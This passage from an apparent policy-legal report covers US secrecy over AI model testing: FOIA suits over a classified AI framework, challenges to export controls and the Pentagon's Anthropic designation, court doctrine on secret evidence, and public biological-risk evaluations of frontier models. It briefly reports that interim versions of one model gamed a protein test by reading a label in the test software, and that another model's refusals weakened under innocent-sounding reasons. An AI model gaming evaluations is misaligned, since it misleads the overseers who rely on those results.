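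On that day Protect Democracy sued all four agencies and asked for a preliminary injunction, an order that takes effect before the case is decided. Its proposed order (Protect Democracy, 2026) would have required the agencies to finish searching by 15 September and hand over the records by 30 September, with an itemized list of anything withheld and the reasons for withholding it (a Vaughn index). Protect Democracy argued in its *Complaint* (2026) that the records would lose their value within weeks because officials apply the framework anew to each model. GOLD EAGLE also appears to depend on legal protections for companies that share information about cyber threats, and Congress had to decide by the end of September whether to renew those protections.

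The Center for Democracy and Technology, a digital-rights group, also requested the framework, and a coalition letter posted by Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026) urged Trump to publish it. The letter accepted that the government might have legitimate reasons to withhold some portions.

Protect Democracy is suing for rules and terms, not biological test results. In its complaint, the group says it is not asking for classified information, including the benchmarks and thresholds mentioned in the framework. The group did not send a request to CAISI or NIST, where biological results would most likely be. Even winning the whole case would probably not make any biological findings public, though the framework might show whether the reviews cover biology.

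According to Bot Mutiny, Protect Democracy used a joint status report on 15 September to narrow its request to four categories: the framework's text, records given to AI companies that set out the terms of GOLD EAGLE, documents identifying the "trusted partners" who get early access to models, and records of the legal authority for both programs. It no longer asked officials to identify every company they had invited or considered. Requesters often narrow requests like this because a smaller search takes staff less time. The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework* reports that the two sides reached an agreement that month, but that the administration then declined to produce key documents.

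Officials refused the request in a letter on 30 October, with a Vaughn index covering all four agencies. They had found 30 records totaling 60 pages. They withheld every page and said they could not reasonably separate any part for release.

| Withheld records | Pages | Exemptions claimed |
|---|---|---|
| "Voluntary AI Framework for Covered Models", dated 31 July | 7 | 1, 3 and 5 |
| Draft executive order on AI security, dated 24 May | 7 | 5 |
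| 28 messages to AI companies naming approved trusted partners, 25 June to 17 September | 46 | 1, 3 and 4 |

The agencies released only the index. It shows that officials were approving partners five weeks before the date on the framework. The only record the agencies identified on the legal authority for the two programs is a draft executive order. The index lists no terms for GOLD EAGLE, so either the search missed them or these offices have no such document.

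The claims differ in strength. A draft order that includes discussion with government lawyers is close to the core of what Exemption 5 protects. The messages may contain business secrets, because officials say they drew the lists of partners from companies' confidential customer lists. The Exemption 5 claim looks weaker for the framework itself. A White House official had called the framework "complete", so it is hard to defend as a draft. Officials had also discussed it with companies that have their own interests in the rules.

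The government also claims the presidential communications privilege, which can protect final documents. But in 2013 a federal judge, Ellen Huvelle, rejected that claim for an unclassified presidential directive on foreign aid. After reviewing the directive privately, she objected that officials were using it as guidance across the government while keeping it from the public. The framework has circulated beyond the government, to private companies.

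The administration cited the same three privileges (presidential communications, legal advice and deliberation) when it refused to release a memo on Trump's acceptance of a jet from Qatar. Truthout's *DOJ Refuses to Release Memo Justifying Trump's $400 Million Jet* (2026) reports that the refusal came nearly 18 months after the request. A White House official defended it as "standard procedure" for cabinet members' advice to the president, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Trump administration invokes executive privilege* (2026). The privilege fits advice to the president more naturally than it fits a set of rules for companies.

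The government bases its Exemption 3 claim on the Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015, which protects technical information about threats and defenses that companies share with the government. Rules that officials wrote themselves do not obviously qualify. No court seems to have ruled on any of these claims.

### Unclassified in August, classified in October

The White House announced on 3 August that the framework was complete, but an official would not say what was in it. Axios' *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors* (2026) quotes the official as saying that "just because things are unclassified" did not mean the White House would "broadcast them to everyone". Less than three months later, the government invoked Exemption 1 and said that disclosure could cause "grave damage to national security".

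The two statements could be consistent if only part of the framework is classified. The June order made the benchmarks and the threshold for covered models secret, and the framework might quote them. Officials could then withhold the passages that quote them, but they would have to release the rest unless another exemption applied. Their statement that no part can be separated and released must therefore depend on Exemptions 3 and 5 for the rest.

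Officials could also have classified the document after 3 August. Executive Order 13526, which governs classification, allows this even after a request arrives, if the information has not been officially released and a senior official personally takes part in reviewing each document. If that happened, the government should be able to tell a judge who classified the framework, when and why. The order uses "serious damage" for Secret and "exceptionally grave damage" for Top Secret, so the phrase "grave damage" does not identify the level of secrecy.

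Officials now say that the secret parts of the framework can't be separated from the rest, which is harder to reconcile with what they showed companies. Axios' *Scoop* (2026) says that officials went over the framework with industry on 4 August, and Fortune's *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private* (2026) says that the companies present agreed to the arrangement. Either the companies sent cleared staff, the document was not yet classified, or the companies received a version without the secret parts. The third possibility would mean that officials have already separated the secret parts from the rest.

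If the whole framework was unclassified in August and nobody has classified it since, Exemption 1 does not apply. Protect Democracy's *Memorandum of Points and Authorities in Support of Plaintiff's Motion* (2026) argues that the order classified only the benchmarking method. But a judge is unlikely to decide the case on the official's remark, because the official spoke anonymously and did not explicitly say that the framework was unclassified. Courts usually require a specific, official disclosure before they hold that the government has given up a claim of secrecy.

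### What a request for a biological report might yield

Suppose CAISI completes a report on whether a publicly available American model helps novices grow a virus, and a professor requests it. The outcome would depend heavily on whether officials had classified it.

| Part of the report | Exemptions the agency would probably claim | Likely result if classified | Likely result if unclassified |
|---|---|---|---|
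| Tasks, answers and transcripts | 1, and 4 if a contractor wrote the questions | Withheld | A contractor's private questions withheld; the government's own hard to protect |
| Scores | 1 and 4 | Withheld if officials explain the harm plausibly | Mostly released |
| Threshold | 1 and 5 | Probably withheld | Released if in use; withheld if only a proposal |
| Conclusion | 1 and 5 | Mostly withheld, perhaps with a general sentence released | Findings released; recommendations withheld |

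The tasks would be the easiest part of the tests for the government to justify withholding. Executive Order 13526 lets officials classify information about the development or use of weapons of mass destruction if its release could damage national security. A judge would probably accept that a set of questions about the hardest steps in making a virus meets that standard.

The agency could have trouble withholding the scores under Exemption 4, because CAISI would have produced them instead of obtaining them from the developer. The developer could reply that a score reveals information about a model it supplied in confidence. This argument is stronger for an unreleased model than for one that any researcher can test. A nondisclosure agreement would support the developer's claim that it expected confidentiality, but the agreement is not itself an exemption.

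The threshold is part of officials' deliberations while they are still debating it. Once they use it to decide which models need restrictions, it is a working rule, and Exemption 5 should no longer protect it. A recommendation to restrict the model would be exempt at first but could lose that protection if the Commerce Secretary publicly adopted the report's reasoning. A vague reference to "our evaluation of the risks", like Jeffrey Kessler's to Congress about the June controls, would probably not count as adopting it.

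Details such as the number of participants, the length of the trial and the grading method should be separable from the dangerous material in either version. A court might order their release even if it upheld the rest of the classification. Specialists could then assess how likely the trial was to detect a real effect, though they still wouldn't know its results.

The professor might not even learn whether the report exists. An agency can refuse to confirm or deny that it has a record if the answer would reveal protected information. Lawyers call this a Glomar response. CAISI could not plausibly give this response about its evaluations in general, because NIST has announced that the center completed more than 40. It might try to give one about a test of a single unreleased model.

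### Asking for declassification

A person who wants a classified report can instead request a mandatory declassification review. The requester identifies the document, and the agency must review it and release whatever no longer needs to be classified. If the agency refuses, the requester can appeal within the agency and then to the Interagency Security Classification Appeals Panel. The panel's members are senior officials from the State, Defense and Justice departments, the National Archives, the Office of the Director of National Intelligence and the national security adviser's office.

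The panel's members know more about classification than most judges, and they have released at least some additional information in most cases decided since the panel began work in 1996. Their independence is limited, though, because they all work for the executive branch, and an agency head can appeal their decisions to the president. Appeals to the panel can take years. If the agency has not answered the original request within a year, the requester can take it directly to the panel.

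This route works best for a specific report that is already known to exist, such as a classified CAISI evaluation of a model that is no longer in use. The agency can still withhold company secrets or privileged advice. People also cannot use this route for information that is the subject of a pending lawsuit, which rules out the framework while Protect Democracy's case continues.

### Which White House offices the law covers

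The Freedom of Information Act applies to some White House offices but not to those whose only function is to advise and assist the president. Courts look mainly at whether an office has substantial authority of its own. In 1971 an appeals court held that the predecessor of the Office of Science and Technology Policy was an agency under the act because it evaluated federal research programs in addition to advising the president. The current office has its own rules for handling requests.

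The Freedom of Information Act does not cover the National Security Council. In *Armstrong v. Executive Office of the President* (1996), the D.C. Circuit ruled two to one that the Council was not an agency, even though the Council had previously accepted information requests. The president chairs the Council and works closely with its staff, and the majority found that it had no substantial authority independent of him. Requesters cannot use declassification review instead, because it excludes information from White House staff and advisory bodies that serve the sitting president.

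The National Cyber Director's office appears to be covered by the Freedom of Information Act. It proposed its own rules for information requests in March 2026, and it answered Protect Democracy's request without claiming that the Act didn't apply to it. In a separate suit, America First Legal (2026), a conservative group, also describes the office as an agency.

Whether the Super Intelligence Force counts as an agency is less certain. Its coordinating role suggests it has some power, but the White House could call it purely advisory because it answers to the president. The administration has made a similar argument about the US DOGE Service, its cost-cutting office. According to American Oversight's *Joint Status Report*, the service preserved the records the nonprofit had requested but refused to produce any because it said it was not an agency.

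Where CAISI's officials keep their reports therefore matters if they move to the White House. The public can request a report held by the Commerce Department, the cyber director or the science office, subject to the exemptions. If only the National Security Council has a copy, the report falls under the Presidential Records Act, and the public generally cannot request it until five years after the president leaves office. For a report written in Trump's current term, that means January 2034 at the earliest.

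## Challenging a decision that rests on secret evidence

Winning a suit for documents doesn't lift a restriction, so a developer or user who wants it lifted has to challenge the restriction itself. Suppose the Commerce Department orders a developer to stop offering a model because a classified trial found that the model helps novices grow a virus. The developer thinks the trial was badly designed, and a vaccine company that used the model every day has lost access. Both have to overcome several legal obstacles before a judge will consider whether the finding is right, and under the export-control law that officials used in June, a judge may never consider that question.

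### Who can sue

A plaintiff needs standing, which means a concrete injury that the government caused and a court can remedy. A developer has standing if a government order forced it to withdraw a product. A customer has more difficulty showing standing, because the order restricts the developer.

Legion LegalTech, which builds litigation software on top of advanced models, sued as a customer over the June export controls. The controls covered only foreign nationals, but Anthropic shut off both models for everyone, so the government could have argued that Anthropic had caused Legion's loss. Legion could have replied that the shutdown was a predictable result of the order, an argument the Supreme Court has accepted in other cases. Legion may also have had a more direct injury. According to *Declaration of Arthur E. Rothrock* (Rothrock, 2026), all of the company's software developers except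 Rothrock, its founder, are based in Canada, so the order probably applied to some of them.

People who think officials have wrongly cleared a dangerous model have almost no chance of overturning the decision in court. In *Clapper v. Amnesty International* (2013), the Supreme Court ruled five to four that lawyers and journalists who feared secret surveillance had no standing, because they could not show that they would be subject to it. Someone who fears a future attack would have the same problem. Courts also presume that they cannot review an agency's decision not to enforce a law.

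### What the export-control law leaves open

Most suits against federal agencies rely on the Administrative Procedure Act of 1946, which lets a judge set aside a decision that is arbitrary or lacks support in the agency's records. The Export Control Reform Act of 2018 exempts decisions made under it from this kind of review. The developer in the example could not ask a judge whether the trial justified the restriction. At most it could appeal within the Commerce Department, whose secretary signed the June order.

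A developer can still claim that officials did something the statute plainly forbids, but courts rarely accept such claims. The Supreme Court compared them to a "Hail Mary pass" in a 2025 case about nuclear waste. In 2022 the D.C. Circuit, the federal appeals court in Washington, refused to suspend the Commerce Department's blacklisting of Changji Esquel, a Chinese textile maker. The company argued that the 2018 law did not let officials blacklist it over human rights abuses, but the court said the company had to show a clear violation of the statute.

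Legion relied partly on such a claim, arguing that the June order exceeded the 2018 law and the president's emergency economic powers, according to MLex's *Anthropic customer Legion LegalTech sues US* (2026). Officials had stretched the law, which they had never before used to restrict access to an AI model. They used an "is-informed" letter, which tells one company that it needs a license, according to Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026). Harvard Law Review also points to an exception in the export regulations for widely distributed software. But a judge could decide every one of these arguments, for or against a developer, without considering whether the model was dangerous or whether the government's test was sound.

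Courts can also still hear constitutional claims. In *Webster v. Doe* (1988), which concerned a man the CIA dismissed after he said he was gay, the Supreme Court held that Congress must say so very clearly if it wants to bar such claims. A developer could claim that officials punished it for its opinions, or denied it due process by giving it no fair chance to respond.

The legal tool officials choose affects how much judicial review they face. If the president restricted the model under his emergency economic powers, a judge could ask whether the evidence supported the order, although the government could show the classified part to the judge alone. Officials with a weak biological finding would have a reason to prefer export controls, because courts review those less.

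### State secrets and the Reynolds crash

If a claim survives, the developer will want the trial's protocol, transcripts and results. The government can resist by invoking the state secrets privilege, which keeps evidence out of a lawsuit when disclosing it could harm national security.

The Supreme Court set out the modern rule in *United States v. Reynolds* (1953). In October 1948 an Air Force B-29 bomber crashed near Waycross, Georgia, during a test of secret electronic equipment. Nine of the 13 men aboard died. The widows of three civilian engineers sued for negligence and asked for the Air Force's accident report. When the government refused to show it even to the trial judge, he ruled for the widows.

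The justices reversed him, six to three. They held that the head of the department must personally consider the matter and formally claim the privilege. The judge must then decide whether there is a "reasonable danger" that disclosure would expose military secrets, and should examine the claim more closely if the plaintiffs badly need the evidence. But a judge who is convinced of the danger should not insist on reading the document, even in private. The justices upheld the Air Force's claim without reading the report, partly because the widows could have questioned the surviving crew members instead. The widows later settled.

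The Air Force declassified the report in the 1990s, and in 2000 Judith Loether, whose father had died in the crash, found it online. It described an engine fire, mistakes by the crew, and the Air Force's failure to make changes it had ordered to keep such engines from overheating. It revealed almost nothing about the secret equipment.

The families asked the courts to reopen the case, arguing that the Air Force had lied. An appeals court refused in 2005, reasoning that officials in the early Cold War could have sincerely feared that even details about a B-29 and its mission would help an enemy. That may be true, but the report would also have helped the widows prove negligence, and a judge could have learned this in an afternoon by reading it. The record of a biological trial could similarly contain both dangerous test questions and an embarrassing mistake in the comparison group, and a judge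 who relied on an official's description would not learn about the mistake.

When the state secrets privilege applies, neither side can use the evidence. The case continues if the plaintiff can prove it some other way, but judges have dismissed suits in which the government could not defend itself without revealing the secret. In challenges to agency decisions, the government can often instead show the classified material only to the judge and rely on it to defend the decision.

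### The right to see the unclassified evidence

A dispute about wind farms produced the best-known limit on secret evidence. In 2012, Ralls, an American company with Chinese owners, bought four wind-farm projects in Oregon near restricted Navy airspace. The Committee on Foreign Investment in the United States (CFIUS), a group of agencies that reviews foreign purchases for security risks, objected, and President Obama ordered Ralls to sell. By law, courts could not review his decision.

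In *Ralls v. CFIUS* (2014), the D.C. Circuit held that this law did not stop Ralls from challenging the procedure. Before taking the company's property, officials had to tell it what they planned, show it the unclassified evidence they were relying on and let it reply. They did not have to show it classified evidence. The court did not decide whether Ralls's wind farms were a threat. Ralls did not get its projects back, and it settled with the government in 2015.

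The D.C. Circuit extended this rule in August 2026. The Pentagon had put Hesai, a Chinese maker of laser sensors for cars, on a list of "Chinese military companies", which cannot receive certain government contracts. In *Hesai Technology Co., Ltd v. United States Department of Defense*, Judge Garcia (2026) wrote that Hesai should have received the unclassified evidence and a chance to answer before officials listed it. The Pentagon said that advance warning would let companies hide their ties to foreign governments. The judges wanted a specific reason to expect that in this case, and noted that Hesai was already on the list when officials decided to list it again. They also refused to assume that a reply would have made no difference, because nobody could know what Hesai would have said.

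An AI developer could cite this ruling to challenge an order like the one in June. Officials would probably answer that the matter was urgent, which is a good reason if the model is already on sale but not if its release is still months away.

The weakness of *Ralls* and *Hesai* is that officials who classify more have to disclose less. If the whole biological trial is classified, the unclassified evidence might be a one-page statement that a test found serious uplift. The developer would have a right to see the statement and respond to it, but would not know which version of the model the testers used or how well people performed without the model.

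### The TikTok rulings

In April 2024 Congress gave the Chinese company ByteDance until 19 January 2025 to sell the video app TikTok or have it banned in the United States. When ByteDance and TikTok sued, the government filed evidence with long passages blacked out and gave the full version only to the judges. TikTok objected that it could not respond to the blacked-out passages without reading them.

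The D.C. Circuit unanimously upheld the law in December 2024, and the Supreme Court did the same in January 2025. Neither court relied on the secret filings. The justices found enough support for the law in the public record, which showed that TikTok collected large amounts of data on some 170 million American users and that Chinese law could force ByteDance to share it. Justice Neil Gorsuch wrote separately that he was glad the Court had declined to consider the classified evidence, because attempts to use such material in court "present obvious constitutional concerns".

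The Supreme Court's TikTok decision is a promising example for a developer, but a limited one. The justices did not forbid secret evidence. They could decide the case without it because the danger Congress acted on could be understood from public facts about the company and Chinese law. They also accepted the government's prediction that China might misuse the data, without requiring proof that it had done so. When officials restrict an AI model because of one classified test, that test may be nearly all the evidence. A judge who disregarded it would have to cancel the order or accept an official's prediction with little evidence to support it.

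### The factory in Khartoum

On 7 August 1998, al-Qaeda bombed the US embassies in Kenya and Tanzania, killing more than 200 people. On 20 August the United States fired cruise missiles at camps in Afghanistan and at the Al-Shifa pharmaceutical factory in Khartoum, Sudan. The strike destroyed the factory and killed a night watchman.

American officials said the factory had links to Osama bin Laden and was involved in making chemical weapons. Their main physical evidence was a soil sample that someone working for the CIA had secretly collected near the building. They said a laboratory had found EMPTA in the sample, a chemical that can be used to make the nerve agent VX. The government did not release the sample or the full laboratory results.

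Its account soon came into doubt. Officials had suggested that the factory made no ordinary medicines, but it was one of Sudan's largest producers of them. They also had not known that a businessman, Salah Idris, had bought it about five months earlier. Outside chemists questioned how much one sample could show and whether the laboratory could have mistaken a pesticide for EMPTA. Idris's lawyers hired Thomas Tullius, a chemist at Boston University, to oversee an analysis of new samples from the site. The analysis found no trace of EMPTA, but a negative result months after an explosion does not prove that the chemical was never there. Senior officials continued to defend the strike.

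The government had also frozen Idris's American bank accounts. He sued in 1999, and officials released the money without having to present their evidence. The factory's owners then sought compensation for the building and lost. In a separate suit, they asked the court to declare that the government had broken international law by refusing to pay, and to order it to retract its claims about bin Laden and chemical weapons.

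In June 2010 all nine judges who heard the case at the D.C. Circuit ruled against the factory's owners. Five said that the suit raised a political question, meaning one that the Constitution leaves to the president and Congress. They reasoned that a judge could not decide whether the officials had told the truth about the factory without deciding whether it was a legitimate target. The other four thought such a broad ruling was unnecessary because the owners had no valid legal claim. The Supreme Court declined to hear the case, and no judge ever examined the soil evidence.

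A developer facing an export order is in a better position than the owners of the Al-Shifa factory, because it is challenging an agency's use of a statute, not a military attack. In *Ralls*, the same court rejected the government's argument that the company's procedural complaint was a political question. But if a president used a secret biological finding to justify bombing a foreign data center, the Al-Shifa ruling would apply almost exactly.

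### The suits of 2026

Legion sued on 23 June 2026 and asked for an emergency order against the export controls. It said the shutdown had done "immediate, irreparable, and existential" harm to its business, according to The Next Web's *Legion LegalTech sues US over Anthropic Fable 5 and Mythos 5 shutdown* (2026). A week later the government withdrew the controls, and Legion dropped the case before any judge had ruled on whether a customer could sue, whether the order was legal or what evidence it was based on. In August, Rothrock swore that the government had still not disclosed its criteria for suspending the models or restoring them.

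Legion might have been able to continue its suit. In *FBI v. Fikre* (2024), the Supreme Court let a man continue his suit after the government took him off its no-fly list, because officials had not shown that they would never put him back. Lutnick had explicitly reserved the right to reconsider the controls. But a small company that has its software back has little reason to pay for a test case, so the government can avoid a ruling by giving in early.

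Anthropic's lawsuits concern an earlier dispute. In March, the Pentagon labeled the company a supply chain risk after it refused to drop limits on military uses of Claude. Hegseth used two laws, so Anthropic sued in two courts on the same day and got opposite results.

Judge Rita Lin of the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California ruled for Anthropic on nearly every claim on 27 August, in her *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026). The government's whole justification was a four-page memo by Emil Michael, the Pentagon official negotiating the disputed contract. He warned that Anthropic could disable or alter Claude during a military operation. Anthropic's staff answered in sworn statements that the company cannot reach a model once it is running on Pentagon systems, and that the Pentagon tests each new version before using it. The government offered no evidence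 to the contrary and dropped the allegation.

Lin also found signs that the security concern was a pretext. Michael wrote his memo one business day after Hegseth publicly ordered the designation. On 4 March, the day after Hegseth signed the designation, Michael told Anthropic that they were "very close" to a deal. Lin concluded that officials had retaliated against the company for its public criticism and had denied it due process. The case shows how quickly a developer can rebut a mistaken technical claim about its own model when it can see the claim. But it did not test how a developer could challenge secret evidence, because the government had filed its entire record publicly.

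The D.C. Circuit upheld the other designation on 25 September by two votes to one. The courts disagreed partly because they applied different laws. The law in the California case covers sabotage by an "adversary", while the one in the Washington case covers "any person" who might "otherwise manipulate" a product, according to National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds the Anthropic Ban*. The majority held that training Claude to refuse certain tasks was manipulation, whatever Anthropic's motives. Judge Gregory Katsas thought the Pentagon could reasonably worry that a defense system using Claude might "fail to engage", according to MeriTalk's *DC Circuit Upholds Pentagon’s Anthropic Supply Chain Risk Designation*. Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented because she did not believe Congress had meant the law to cover an American company that openly builds safety restrictions into its products.

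The two courts also differed over how far to trust the government. *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026), a critical commentary by the law firm Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer, reports that the D.C. Circuit majority accepted that the matter was urgent, noting that war with Iran had begun within days of the dispute. Lin found no urgency because the Pentagon itself decides when to install a new version of Claude. The majority also said that hearing from Anthropic beforehand "would not have affected" Hegseth's decision, as quoted from the company's petition in The Vanguard USA's *Anthropic seeks D.C. Circuit rehearing on supply chain label*. Less than six weeks earlier, in *Hesai*, other judges of the same court had refused to assume that a prior response would make no difference. One relevant difference between the cases is that Anthropic had been able to respond after the designation,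 which the Pentagon reaffirmed on 3 June, according to Foretek's *Anthropic Files Protective Appeal Of Pentagon Designation* (2026).

Both rulings were in force in late November. Lin's permanent injunction blocks the designation under one law, but the designation under the other still restricts defense contractors, according to National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds Anthropic FASCSA Designation*. On 13 October Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit to rehear the case, and the government opposed the request on 18 November (Foretek, 2026, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*). The full court had not announced a decision. Morse expects it to grant a rehearing because it has reversed rulings that favored the executive branch in three major cases since 2018 (Morse, 2026, *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*).

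Even an expedited case can be slow for an AI company. The D.C. Circuit agreed to expedite Anthropic's case but took 200 days from petition to ruling, and in April it refused to suspend the designation in the meantime. The Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* quotes the court's reasoning that the company faced a "relatively contained risk of financial harm", which the judges weighed against interfering with the military during a conflict. Officials could make a similar argument to defend a biological finding, citing the risk of an epidemic.

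### Reading a finding and testing it

Suppose a judge does see the report of a classified biological trial. In this hypothetical report, the main finding is that three times as many novices succeeded with the model as without it. A table on a later page lists the counts, which are nine of 30 with the model and three of 30 without it. A statistician would notice at once that a gap at least this large would appear by chance about one time in ten even if the model made no difference. A judge reading alone might well remember only that the model tripled the success rate.

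Judges have four main ways to handle secret evidence, and some are better than others for finding a mistake like this.

| Procedure | What the judge gains | What the judge still lacks |
|---|---|---|
| In camera review | The full report | Anyone to point out its faults |
| Unclassified summary | The developer's answer to the main points | Assurance that the summary is fair and complete |
| Cleared lawyers for the developer | Criticism from someone who has read the report and wants to defeat it | Scientific knowledge, unless a cleared expert helps the lawyers |
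| Court-appointed expert | An independent opinion on the design, data and scoring | A repeat of the test, unless the expert can arrange one |

In camera review mostly lets a judge read a finding. The judge can see that a report does not match what officials told the public, or that a file contains no experimental trial. Such review would have helped the Reynolds widows, because anyone can understand that the Air Force had failed to make changes it had ordered. It is much less useful when the mistake is in the choice of laboratory task or comparison group.

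An unclassified summary lets the people who know the model best respond to the evidence. If the developer learns which version the testers used, what kind of task they set and how many people took part, it can run a similar trial and give the judge the results. In 2012 an appeals court ruled that the Treasury, which had frozen an Oregon charity's assets over alleged links to terrorism, should have considered giving the charity a summary or letting a lawyer with security clearance see the evidence. But the court also found that the charity would have lost anyway. In 2009 Britain's highest court ruled that people under house-arrest-style orders must be told enough about the secret case against them to instruct their lawyers effectively. That rule grew out of severe limits on personal liberty, so a company that has lost the right to sell a product may not be entitled to as much information.

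Cleared lawyers can read the secret evidence. Lawyers for prisoners at Guantánamo Bay read it in a secure room but cannot tell their clients what it says. Britain uses "special advocates", who generally need permission to speak to the person they represent once they have seen the secret material. In an AI case, a lawyer who could not consult the developer's engineers would miss technical faults that the engineers would easily spot. Some developers could avoid this problem. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California noted that Anthropic had obtained a Top Secret facility clearance after 18 months of vetting, so some of its staff could probably read a secret finding if officials agreed. A company like Legion has no such staff. Judges are also reluctant to overrule officials who refuse a lawyer a clearance or access to a document.

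A judge can best test a biological claim by appointing an expert. Federal judges already have this power, and in 1988 the D.C. Circuit let a judge use a special master with a security clearance to examine classified documents about the failed mission to rescue American hostages in Iran. The court that approves secret surveillance keeps a list of outside advisers with security clearances, some of whom have technical expertise. A similar list for AI cases could draw on the members of a cleared panel.

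The court's expert would need the protocol, the individual results and the records of which model the testers used. If possible, the expert should also have the agency give the same test to rival models that are still on sale. Repeating a set of questions might take days, and the comparison could show that the restriction was pointless even if the original score was right. Laboratory trials would take months to repeat, so the expert could usually check only the analysis. The developer's security-cleared lawyers should be able to question the expert, because a judge who cannot evaluate the government's virologist would also have difficulty evaluating the one the court appoints.

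None of this would help a developer under current export-control law, because judges cannot consider whether the evidence supports an order and so would have no use for an expert on it. Congress would have to let courts review orders that restrict access to an AI model and set a short deadline for that review. It could keep the exemption from review for ordinary export licenses, which often depend on officials' judgments about foreign governments that judges are poorly placed to second-guess.

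## Checking a secret finding against public evidence

Outsiders who cannot see the government's test of a model can often run a similar one. If officials say that a commercially available model helps novices make a virus, independent testers can give it comparable tasks and see whether the results fit the claim. Anthropic did something like this in June, when it tried Amazon's jailbreak on other companies' models.

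How a secret finding compares with public evidence depends on exactly what the finding claims. A finding that a model is "dangerous" has to specify the model version, the type of user, the task and the alternative to using the model, such as searching the internet. An outsider can then look for a public result on the same ability and ask how likely that result would be if the officials were wrong.

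Passing an easy test is weak evidence that a model is dangerous. In an invented example, 95 percent of dangerous models pass a written virology test, but so do 80 percent of harmless ones. Someone who initially put the chance that a model was dangerous at 20 percent should raise it to only about 23 percent if the model passes, but lower it to about 6 percent if it fails. Public tests of this kind can therefore weaken an official warning more than they can support it.

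### A week with GPT-5.5

SecureBio, a nonprofit that studies catastrophic biological risks, has published a detailed outside assessment of two unreleased versions of OpenAI's GPT-5.5, which it had access to from 2 to 9 April 2026. The filters that normally block dangerous biological content were off, but the models could still refuse to answer.

SecureBio gave the later version four sets of questions:

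| Test | Subject | Score | Refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| Virology Capabilities Test | Practical virology, especially fixing failed experiments | 52.0% | None |
| Molecular Biology Capabilities Test | Common laboratory methods | 56.2% | None |
| Human Pathogen Capabilities Test | Laboratory work on viruses of special concern | 64.7% | 0.1% |
| World Class Bio | Knowledge that only a handful of experts have | 53.2% | 4.9% |

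The model outscored every human expert on all four tests, except for one person who answered only two World Class Bio questions. SecureBio ran each test at least ten times, and its margins of error are all below one percentage point. These margins don't include the much larger uncertainty about how well a written score predicts performance in a laboratory.

The results were less clear when the model had to carry out longer jobs with software tools. On three tasks, which included designing DNA fragments and programming a laboratory robot, it matched or beat its predecessor, GPT-5.4, and beat the median expert, but it set no records. On a separate set of nine protein-design tasks, it refused so often that SecureBio could conclude little. After some refusals, it supplied part of the answer anyway.

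Three biologists with doctorates also spent about 22 hours talking with the two versions. The models mostly kept to general advice on risky subjects, which SecureBio thought would limit the uplift for novices while still helping experienced scientists. Giving an innocent-sounding reason for a request sometimes weakened a refusal. SecureBio did not systematically try to break the safeguards and said it was unsure whether they would stop a highly motivated user.

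If an official had announced that GPT-5.5 knew as much practical virology as an expert, this assessment would have strongly supported the claim. It would not have shown whether the model enabled novices to make a virus, because nobody did any laboratory work. It also would not have shown whether the safeguards made the model safe.

### What the developers report

Anthropic has two thresholds for chemical and biological weapons. A model reaches CB-1 if it can significantly help people with basic technical training, such as a science degree, make or obtain and then use a known type of weapon that could cause catastrophic harm. It reaches CB-2 if it can replace the scarce experts whom a well-resourced team would need to develop a new type.

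Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos 5 and Fable 5 treats the underlying model as having reached CB-1 but not CB-2, and calls the judgment about CB-2 "much less clear" than for earlier models. Anthropic thinks the model can probably speed up expert teams working on new biological weapons and make them more likely to succeed, but is too weak at generating ideas and recovering from serious errors to replace most world-class experts.

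The strongest evidence that Mythos 5 might be close to CB-2 came from a harmless exercise. Six biologists, each paired with an expert in using AI, had 16 hours to plan how to protect crops from an engineered fungus. Two of the three teams with a general biologist beat all three teams with a plant-disease specialist. Independent graders estimated that the plans would have taken 40 to 95 working days without AI. But every team had the model, so the exercise cannot show how far ahead the plant-disease specialists would have been without it, and six teams is a very small sample.

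Anthropic reached the same verdict, CB-1 but not CB-2, on Claude Opus 5 in July and Claude Mythos 5.1 in September. For Mythos 5.1, it asked experts to rate the uplift from 0 (nothing beyond textbooks or a simple search) to 4 (rare insights comparable to a world-leading expert's). Two chemists rated the model as comparable to a knowledgeable specialist, and a third rated it 0. The biologists' median rating was 2. An official who consulted only one of the chemists could have reported in good faith that the danger was great or that there was none, depending on which chemist it was.

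OpenAI calls its two levels High and Critical. A model is High if it can give novices meaningful help in creating known severe threats. It is Critical if it can help an expert develop a highly dangerous new threat, or complete the whole engineering process without human help. In the *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), OpenAI treats Astra as High in biology and chemistry as a precaution, and says it does not need to treat the model as Critical in those areas. Astra's Critical rating in September was for cyber capabilities.

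Astra passed OpenAI's thresholds on three of the four tests for the High level. The company may retire two of those three because models now do so well on them that the scores are not very informative. Astra fell short on all four current tests for the Critical level, which measure how well a model predicts the results of unpublished biological experiments.

OpenAI also disclosed a flaw in an older test, which it is retiring. The model had to find the one protein in each group of five that would bind to a target, without knowing that there was only one. Some interim versions of Astra inferred the number from a label in the test software. Government testers could make a similar mistake, and if they kept the test secret, outside specialists could not spot it.

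### Two companies, two yardsticks

Because the definitions differ, a model could be below the upper threshold at one company and above it at the other. Anthropic says Mythos 5 can probably speed up experts working on new weapons, which is close to OpenAI's definition of Critical. Anthropic places the model below CB-2 because it does not replace those experts. OpenAI relies heavily on test scores, so it might not rate the model Critical either, but nobody can tell from the labels alone.

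Anthropic and OpenAI set different thresholds even when they use related tests. Both use one from Dyno Therapeutics, in which the model predicts whether altered versions of a harmless virus, of a kind used in gene therapy, will assemble properly. Anthropic considers a result notable if its model beats ESM-2, an openly available protein model, and every Claude model it tested from Sonnet 4.6 onward has done so. OpenAI requires a score of 0.600. Astra scored 0.528, which is below that threshold but well above ESM-2's 0.288. The companies also give their models different amounts of data and calculate the scores differently, so these results don't show that Claude is better at the task than Astra.

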